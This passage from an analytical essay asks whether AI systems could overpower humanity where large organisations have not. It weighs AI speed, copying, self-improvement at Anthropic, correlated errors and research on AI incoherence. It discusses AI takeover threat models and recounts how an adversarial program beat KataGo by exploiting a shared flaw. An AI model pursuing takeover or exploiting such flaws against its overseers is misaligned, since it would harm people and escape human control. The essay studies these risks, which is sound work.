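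She thinks cleverness makes surprisingly little difference within a single society. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and remarks that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The Manhattan Project took several years even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on its staff.

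Grace uses this argument to cast doubt on the power of a single AI system that is somewhat smarter than a person. But if power comes from shared knowledge and coordination, large organisations should have a lot of power, because they bring together more of both than any individual can. It would then be odd to explain their failure to take over by saying they are not smart enough, since individual intelligence is not the main source of power.

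One reply is that a company does not own most of the knowledge it uses. It buys tools, hires graduates and reads research, as its competitors do. Grace similarly argues that clever individuals can buy a larger share of society's technology but do not get technology far ahead of everybody else's. A company that wanted to overpower society would need a large private stock of knowledge, but most companies make their money by selling what they know.

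Individual and collective intelligence may not be clearly separate. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, suggests that humans became individually intelligent because they needed to understand and plan with one another. If so, an organisation does more than add up separate minds, and comparing it with a lone genius may miss what it does best.

### Does limited intelligence explain the record?

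Companies' limited intelligence helps explain why none has outwitted the rest of humanity. To take over by cunning, a company would need strategies that governments, rivals and the public could neither foresee nor counter. The evidence from chess and the best-of-many model suggests that organisations lack such strategies, because a clever person could think of their best plans and other clever people could recognise them.

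Limited intelligence explains less well why no organisation has taken over the world by force, because doing so does not require superhuman intelligence. The East India Company conquered much of India with soldiers, loans and alliances with local rulers. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, an enormous advantage that it owed to the collective intelligence of the Manhattan Project. It did not use them to take control of the world, partly because it lacked the capability. Its arsenal was small at first, and planners doubted that it could defeat the Soviet Union quickly. But hardly anybody in the American government was trying to conquer the world, and greater intelligence would not by itself have given them that aim.

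Destroying things also takes less intelligence than ruling them. Governments built their nuclear arsenals with ordinary human intelligence, and a more intelligent government might be safer, because it would be less likely to act on a false alarm. But organisations' limited intelligence probably gives people some protection from extinction, since a much more capable organisation might find a way to kill everybody.

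## Would the limits on organisations' intelligence hold for AI systems?

Organisations do most of their thinking in human brains, which they cannot speed up, enlarge, copy or redesign. Arbital argues that a superintelligent AI could do all of these to its own mind, and also use tactics no human has imagined. If so, the limits that make organisations easier to outwit would give people little protection from such a system. Today's AI systems already have some of these advantages, but to very different degrees.

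### Faster thought

Hiring lets a company finish more work, but every employee still thinks at human speed. An AI system runs on chips, so better chips or software can speed up all of its thinking, including the steps that workers cannot divide among themselves. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person would finish planning that would take a person a year in about five weeks.

Language models already write faster than anyone can read. OpenAI researchers who use AI agents can test an experimental tool in one day instead of several, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

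The gain from faster thinking is smaller when a project has to wait for something else, such as a drug trial or a new factory. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science in which progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she does not expect medicine to be one of them. She also suspects that people with good AI tools could nearly keep up with independent AI systems on large, slow decisions. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but will not make much better investments than someone with a calculator. Speed matters far more in a contest such as a cyberattack, which could be over before the defenders can coordinate a response.

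### One larger mind

When a problem is too hard for any one employee, a company can put more people on it, but they have to explain their ideas to one another in words. An AI developer can train a larger model, or let a model use more computing power on the problem, and the extra thinking happens inside a single model.

AlphaGo Zero overcame this limit in Go by learning only from games against itself. In 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, a result no company could have achieved by hiring more Go players.

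Most work has no score as clear as the result of a Go game. The best-known measure of AI progress on longer tasks comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

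*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when *t* = *h*, and *h* is its 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works on them.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than three years later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

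By then the test was running short of tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR came to describe measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracker.

The estimates below that ceiling have problems too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps are the same size on METR's chart. The chart therefore probably makes some of the early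 progress after GPT-4 look more impressive than it was.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Business strategy may resemble Go, as Arbital claims, but only in being hard to divide. AI systems have not shown that they can master it as they mastered Go.

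Larger models seem able to process more of a problem at once. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of problems, and did especially well on problems that require several steps of reasoning in a row.

### Reliability in real work

Companies have begun to publish figures on how AI agents perform in their own work, where tasks are messier than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing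 the software that runs finished models.

Work that nobody checks requires an agent to succeed more than half the time. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart imply tasks more than 30 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR bases its estimates on the time a skilled programmer new to the job would take, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast.

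Even with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right, a ten-step plan will work only about 11% of the time if nobody corrects mistakes. Organisations deal with this by having people check one another's work. OpenAI's researchers also check their agents' work, which can contain serious mistakes even when it looks finished, but an AI system acting alone would have to catch its own mistakes.

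### Copies

A company cannot copy its best employee, so it has to find, train and pay somebody else, who may be worse at the job and will have different priorities. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of its best model at once, and according to Arbital, the copies of a superintelligence can be expected to cooperate perfectly.

Running copies costs money, however. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top 10% by usage used at least $23,000 worth.

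Whether a team of agents does better than one agent depends on the task. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test of research questions, where the assistants could search for different things at the same time. But the team also processed far more text, and Anthropic found that the amount of text explained most of the differences in performance on a related test, so the advantage may have come largely from extra computing power.

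*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, makes a fairer comparison between single agents and teams by trying to give them similar resources across 180 set-ups. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Arbital describes the same pattern in people, with aircraft design as a task that divides well and Go as one that does not. Copying a model evidently does not remove the difficulty of working together, though newer models may coordinate better.

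Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

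Copies of a single model should be even more alike, so asking a thousand of them for ideas may add little. In the best-of-many model, the expected quality of the best of a thousand ideas is about 120 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 146 at a correlation of 0.5. A copy is also a poor reviewer of the original's work if it overlooks the same problems.

A weakness shared by several AI systems can be severe. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring of stones that it failed to defend. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 against a top program. Other leading Go programs had the same flaw.

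If powerful AI systems have flaws like this, people might be able to stop a very large number of copies by finding a single flaw. But they would have to find it in time, and KataGo's went unnoticed for years while people played against it every day.

### AI that improves AI

According to Arbital, an AI system could gain far more than a company from investing in its own intelligence, because it could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. No AI system does this alone yet, but AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones.

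The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's main measure was Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many tests.

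*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) report how much the answer depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
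| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

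Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers can use those marks to train models.

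In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they need not contradict its much lower estimate. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up 55% of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

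People still do much of the work that AI has not sped up. METR heard that AI was helping researchers more than replacing them. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to speed up the work people still do, and each improvement would have to make the next one easier. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

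In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

So far, the self-improving system is a company made up of people and AI systems. Companies used to have no way to improve the minds that did their thinking. At Anthropic, that limit has started to weaken while humans are still in charge.

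### Strategies that nobody would think of

People can usually follow a company's strategy, because other people thought of it. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol showed that an AI system can find good ideas that experts would reject. How much this matters outside games depends on what Grace calls "headroom", the room to do better than people already do.

There is no headroom in noughts and crosses, where a competent adult already plays perfectly. There may be little in long-range weather forecasting, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until nobody, however clever, can predict the result. She expects more headroom where people use clumsy mental methods. For instance, she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy.

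Competition is harder to classify. An AI system might write far more persuasive advertisements than any person could, but people might soon learn to resist them, or use AI to help them do so. Grace describes a world in which highly skilled AI prosecutors face highly skilled AI defence lawyers and little changes. This is reassuring only if defences improve about as fast as attacks, and it doesn't address attacks that need to succeed only once.

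### Small beside a society

Grace's most important objection concerns scale. She argues that nobody should expect an AI system somewhat more capable than one person to produce better weapons than the Manhattan Project did, because the project had about a hundred thousand people.

This is a strong argument against fearing a single system that is slightly better than a human, but developers run more than one. A person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so about 24,000 copies working day and night at human speed would match the hours of 100,000 people. At ten times human speed, 2,400 would be enough. Grace acknowledges that a set of AI systems could together make great progress. She also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, though the experiments with teams suggest that coordination is still a weakness.

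Comparing AI copies with the Manhattan Project by hours worked overstates what the copies could do. Most of the project's people built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and software cannot do that work without machines or willing humans. A hundred thousand copies would also be less inventive than a hundred thousand people, because the copies would share blind spots.

As an exception to her argument, Grace says one entity could get far ahead in a field where few people work and the best of them make most of the difference. Frontier AI research may be such a field, and the argument failing there would be worse than in almost any other field.

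She also expects AI systems to sell their intellectual work like everyone else instead of building up a private stock of knowledge. The proceeds would go to their owners, so the systems would gain little power. At Anthropic, however, the recent acceleration came from unreleased models that the company used internally. These models are a kind of private stock, though they belong to the company and may be only months ahead of what competitors have.

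### When would the limit fall?

People who argue that AI is dangerous can accept most of what Grace says about slightly superhuman systems, because they expect developers to keep building more capable ones until some can outdo humanity as a whole. In their view, her argument is relevant only to when the danger will arrive.

One objection is that overpowering the world takes more capability as technology improves. A modern soldier could defeat a band of ancient warriors but cannot conquer the world, because everyone's weapons have improved. Similarly, by the time an AI system could have overpowered the world of 2022, people will have better AI tools and more experience of controlling AI. Defenders of the argument reply that AI may improve much faster than people learn to handle it. They also doubt that people can learn by trial and error if a system's faults stay hidden until it is powerful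 enough to do irreversible harm.

Several forecasters shortened their estimates after METR's report on Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi argues that they should have done so months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same trend. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI becomes able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months. Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

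Much of this disagreement is about whether progress on tasks that a computer can mark will carry over to tasks that need judgement. If it carries over slowly, AI systems will overcome different limits at different times. Breaking into a computer network is easy to mark, because the attacker either gets in or does not, so developers can train models on it directly. A strategy for overpowering humanity is extremely hard to mark, because nobody can practise it thousands of times and see which attempts succeed. In that case, AI systems are likely to become superhuman hackers well before they become superhuman strategists, and people who wanted to use them could supply the strategy in the meantime.

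## How coherent is a large organisation?

An organisation with obedient staff and plenty of intelligence could still achieve little if its people worked towards so many different ends that their efforts cancelled out. This is why Grace suggests corporations may not be coherent enough to destroy the world.

### What coherence means

Coherence is the degree to which one consistent set of goals can explain what a system does. It covers at least three properties: having consistent preferences, having a single goal, and not undermining itself. An organisation can have one of them without the others.

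If a board with consistent preferences would rather expand in India than in Brazil, and in Brazil than in Mexico, it will also prefer India to Mexico. If it preferred Mexico to India instead, it could keep switching between the three plans indefinitely, paying for each change. Coherence theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences, if it also meets some further conditions, acts as though it were maximising a single utility function. According to Arbital, neither companies nor the people who work for them meet the conditions of these theorems.

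An organisation can have several goals and still have consistent preferences. For example, a university that values teaching, research and its reputation has consistent preferences if it always trades these off in the same way.

An organisation undermines itself when one part of it undoes the work of another. For years, the European Union subsidised tobacco farmers while paying for campaigns against smoking, and each policy had its supporters.

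A system with ten goals could threaten people as much as a system with one, if none of the ten depended on people surviving. Inconsistent preferences matter more than the number of goals, because they weaken the argument that a system will try to control every resource it can. Self-undermining behaviour is the most promising explanation for why large organisations have not destroyed the world, because it directly reduces what they can achieve.

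### Managers and owners

A company's owners have to rely on managers and employees who have their own interests and whose work is hard to observe. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the manager or employee as the agent.

A simple calculation shows how far their interests can differ. Suppose that a manager owns a fraction *a* of a company, and can spend its money on something that costs the company *c* and is worth *b* to her personally. She comes out ahead whenever

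*b* > *ac*.

If a manager owns 1% of the company's shares, a private jet that costs the company $5 million costs her only $50,000, so she gains from it if it is worth more than that to her. If she owned the whole company, she would gain only if the jet were worth more than $5 million to her.

The same gap can protect the public. Arbital points out that managers who had a rival company's chief executive assassinated would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Executives may also turn down profitable plans because they fear legal trouble for themselves.

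However, employees can also do harm the owners never wanted. Managers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, set such demanding sales targets that staff opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank eventually estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts were potentially unauthorised, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle government investigations. Although the employees were pursuing their own targets quite coherently, the bank as a whole was damaging itself.

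### Departments with different goals

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) described a company as a coalition whose members never fully agree about its goals. For example, a sales department wants to give customers whatever they ask for, while a factory manager wants long, steady production runs.

According to Cyert and March, companies usually set an acceptable level for each of their conflicting goals and deal with whichever problem is most pressing, rather than working out an exact trade-off. A company might please its customers one month and steady its production the next. Cyert and March called this "sequential attention to goals". It lets people with conflicting aims work together for years without settling their disagreement, but it also makes the company's behaviour depend on which problem came up last.

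The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied these ideas to governments. He asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. They would assume that one player was choosing the moves to try to win. After several games, they might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving the pieces, each following its own routine. Or they might conclude that several players were bargaining over every move, and that one had let the team lose a knight because the loss made his own rook more important.

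Allison described three models of government action. In Model I, a government is a single rational actor with one set of goals. In Model II, its actions are the output of organisations that follow established procedures. In Model III, its actions result from bargaining among officials and may be ones that no official would have chosen.

He then used all three to explain why the United States responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Under Model I, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than doing nothing and less dangerous than an attack. Models II and III explain details that Model I leaves out.

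On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The successful flight took place ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pushed for less risky methods, such as drones, while the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued over whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, but its pilots first had to learn to fly the CIA's planes.

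Many of President Kennedy's advisers initially wanted a small, precise air strike on the missiles. The Air Force did not study one in detail that week. Its planners said the missiles were mobile, so destroying them would take extensive bombing, with as many as 500 flights. After the government had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that the Soviet forces would need six days to move and reassemble the missiles.

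Allison also suspected that the Navy had ignored an order from Kennedy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, a move that would have given Soviet leaders more time to think. He based this suspicion on where sailors boarded one of the ships, and admitted that his account was somewhat speculative.

Allison's models have had many critics. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argued that several of his main claims about routines were logically mistaken, and that Models II and III overlap because both seem to involve several imperfectly rational decision-makers with conflicting goals. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book failed to explain the crisis.

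Bendor and Hammond also pointed out that people who share a goal can still find it very hard to coordinate, because each of them sees a different part of the situation and somebody has to decide who should tell what to whom. An organisation can therefore undermine itself even if everyone in it wants the same thing.

Yet the quarrels in Washington did not stop the American government from getting what it most wanted. Within two weeks of Kennedy learning about the missiles, the Soviet Union had agreed to remove them, partly in return for a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

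### Votes that contradict one another

A group can also be inconsistent when every one of its members is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In an example from *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the subject, a panel of experts votes on three linked propositions:

- *p*: annual carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold.
- If *p* then *q*: if emissions are above that threshold, the world will warm by at least 2°C over the next two decades.
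- *q*: the world will warm by at least 2°C over the next two decades.

The panel in the example consists of three equal groups, but three people are enough to produce the problem.

| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Expert B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Expert C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the experts contradicts themselves. Expert B thinks emissions are above the threshold but will not cause 2°C of warming, and Expert C thinks emissions are not above the threshold. But a majority thinks emissions are above the threshold, a majority thinks this would cause 2°C of warming, and a majority thinks the warming will not happen.

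We can calculate how often this would occur if opinions were random. Each expert can accept or reject *p* and accept or reject *q*, and in standard logic those two choices determine whether they accept "if *p* then *q*". That gives four consistent combinations for each expert, and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the panel. The majority contradicts itself in six of these, or about 9%. In a very large group with random opinions, the figure would be about 25%. Real opinions are not random, and contradictions become less common the more people agree.

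List and Pettit discuss in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) whether the dilemma arises only under majority voting in contrived cases. It is fairly general. *Paradoxes* explains that the problem can arise whenever the issues a group votes on include a set of at least three propositions that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. Most complicated decisions involve a set like this. A company's board might agree in March that demand will grow, agree in June that growing demand would justify a new factory, and then vote against the factory in September.

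The panel could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two propositions and accepting whatever follows from them, but it would then predict warming that most of its members do not expect. *The Logical Space of Democracy* (List 2011) showed that some such sacrifice is unavoidable for all but the simplest decisions, because a procedure can do at most two of three things: cope with every mix of opinions, respect the majority, and always give consistent results.

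Companies often give up majority rule, since a chief executive can decide alone. The dilemma is therefore more of a problem for boards, courts and parliaments than for firms with a powerful boss. *Collective Wisdom* similarly observes that whether a group can count as something like an agent depends on how its members organise themselves. A central bank's interest-rate committee may qualify, but a random crowd of pedestrians does not.

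### Are cleverer organisations less coherent?

In a 2023 post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, which predicts that smarter agents will generally act less coherently than simpler ones. He got the idea by considering humans, who seem to be the smartest animals yet constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking 14 scientists he knew for help. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other. He did not tell the participants his theory.

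When he averaged people's rankings, the organisations that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. He found the same pattern among living creatures and AI models.

The survey is weak evidence about how organisations behave. Sohl-Dickstein described it as a pilot study and noted that the participants were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings for coherence differed greatly. One likely reason is that his question combined having consistent preferences, pursuing a single goal and not undermining oneself. One person could rank a company as coherent because it always seeks profit, while another could rank it as incoherent because its departments fight.

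People may also mistake complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but seem less coherent because people understand less of what they do. Similarly, a government with a complicated plan could look more confused than a small charity with a simple one.

The choice of organisations could also have created the pattern. Participants probably listed well-known organisations, and an organisation needs some strength to become well known. If either intelligence or coherence is enough, the list would leave out most organisations that had neither. Among the rest, the more intelligent organisations would tend to be less coherent, even if the two qualities were unrelated in organisations generally.

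A more objective test might measure how much of an organisation's money or staff time goes to things other than its mission. Sohl-Dickstein proposed this but admitted it would require awkward choices, such as whether to count a charity's fundraising as part of its mission.

He also considered the opposite possibility, that organisations make people more coherent. Rules and a clear mission might let a large group pursue a goal more steadily than its members could alone.

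### Does incoherence make organisations weak?

Even if larger and cleverer organisations are less coherent, they may still be more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged this himself. He suggested that an entity's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it uses coherently:

effective power ≈ capability × coherence.

Suppose one organisation has a capability of 100 and uses half of it coherently, which gives it an effective power of 50. Another has a capability of 1,000 but uses only a fifth of it coherently, which gives it an effective power of 200. The second is much less coherent but four times as powerful. It would be the weaker of the two only if its coherence fell below 5%.

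These numbers are invented, because nobody has a scale for either quantity. The formula also assumes that incoherent effort is merely wasted. But one department may undo another's work, making the organisation weaker than the formula implies, or the organisation's confusion may hurt outsiders, making it more dangerous. People usually judge an organisation's capability by what it has achieved. Internal quarrels have already reduced those achievements, so multiplying by coherence may count the same weakness twice.

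Large organisations can also become much more coherent when they have a strong reason to. During the Second World War, American military spending rose from about 2% of national output to nearly 40%. Car makers stopped producing cars for civilians in early 1942 and made tanks, engines and aircraft instead. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, although most of its workers did not know what they were making. Its leaders did not need every worker to share their goal, because they could divide the work into tasks that people could do without knowing the overall purpose.

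That focus outlasted the project's original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

Other wartime governments were far less coherent. Japan's army and navy ran separate atomic research programmes, and in Germany even the postal ministry paid for its own nuclear research. Neither country came close to a bomb. A lack of money, materials and time probably held them back more than these divisions did.

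Incoherence did not stop Nazi Germany from committing atrocities. Its ministries, party offices and security services had overlapping powers and competed for Hitler's favour, yet the state conquered most of Europe and murdered about six million Jews. Some historians think the competition made its policies more extreme, because officials tried to outdo one another in carrying out what they believed Hitler wanted.

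Incoherence therefore protects better against some dangers than others. It can ruin a long and difficult project in which many parts have to fit together, such as taking permanent control of the world, but mass killing often needs much less coordination.

Wartime focus also tends to be temporary. The United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces in 1945 and only about 1.5 million two years later, because most of them wanted to go home once the enemy had surrendered. An organisation trying to rule the world would have to stay focused for decades, through changes of leadership and without a common enemy. Uniting people behind a plan to wipe out humanity would be even harder, but mainly because they would not want to die. To that extent, incoherence is part of the human staffing explanation.

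### Disasters that nobody chose

For organisations with very dangerous weapons, incoherence can itself be a threat. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces. Some researchers believed good design, training and backup systems could make even very dangerous technology safe. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another. Sagan concluded that the history of nuclear weapons fitted the pessimistic view better.

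He paid particular attention to conflicting goals. Military units want to be safe, but they also want to keep to their schedules, protect their budgets and avoid blame. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force test-launched a missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base because the test was already scheduled. Crews at the same base had recently put nuclear warheads on other missiles to prepare for war. If Soviet observers had known about the warheads and detected the launch, they could have taken it for an attack.

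Safety measures can undermine one another too. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber on duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed several miles from the station. If it had hit the station, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, as they would have expected after a Soviet attack.

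Allison gave an older example of how an organisation's routines can lead to war. He argued that in 1914 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia could order his army to mobilise fully or not at all, because it had no workable plan for partial mobilisation. If the tsar had understood the consequences of full mobilisation, he would have known that ordering it meant choosing war.

Bargaining can have the same effect. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who designed Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, warned beforehand that he had no confidence of winning a war that lasted two or three years. Allison used this case to challenge the assumption that governments will never do anything suicidal. In his view, to predict whether a government will attack, people should ask whether an attack would solve a problem for any of its members, as well as whether it would be good for the country.

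None of the incidents that Sagan studied led to nuclear war, but a more coherent government would have been less likely to test a missile during a crisis. For a nuclear-armed state, incoherence makes a deliberate takeover of the world harder but an accidental war more likely, and it is not clear which effect is larger. An ordinary company has few ways to cause a global catastrophe by accident, so incoherence probably makes it safer.

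## Would incoherence make AI systems less dangerous?

If AI systems are as incoherent as large organisations, they too will struggle to carry out a long and difficult plan, such as taking over the world. People who fear AI usually assume instead that a system with the wrong goal would pursue it steadily for as long as it took.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models fail. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had run a survey in 2023 which suggested that cleverer entities seem less coherent. A model pursuing a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, while an incoherent model's mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next.

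To tell these apart, they gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. If the right answer is A and a model picks B every time, all its error is bias. If it picks A on one attempt, C on the next and then D, much of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

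error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

At 0, every mistake is consistent. At 1, the model's average answer is right and all the error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, tried to fix faults in real software, and responded to safety questions on subjects such as being switched off. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed, so they could distinguish a model that always failed the same check from one that failed different checks each time.

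Their most robust finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern remained when they compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all the general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but no more consistent on the hardest ones and perhaps less so, though that trend was noisy.

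In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If powerful AI systems develop in the same way, they will be more likely to pursue the right goal badly than to pursue a wrong one efficiently.

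Combining several attempts makes a model more consistent. Averaging *E* answers from o4-mini reduced the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size and did not change the bias. This works well for exam questions, but once an agent has sent a payment, it cannot average that payment with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagined an AI system that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still worried about badly chosen training goals, because a model that learns such a goal well will make the same harmful mistake consistently.

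They also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces text one step at a time, and very few of the systems that could do this would move steadily towards a fixed goal. But very few of them would write grammatical English either, and training has produced models that do. Companies are now putting enormous effort into training models to complete long tasks.

### What the ratio leaves out

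Critics soon objected that error-incoherence says nothing about how much systematic error remains. Two imaginary models show why this matters.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| **Model B** | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

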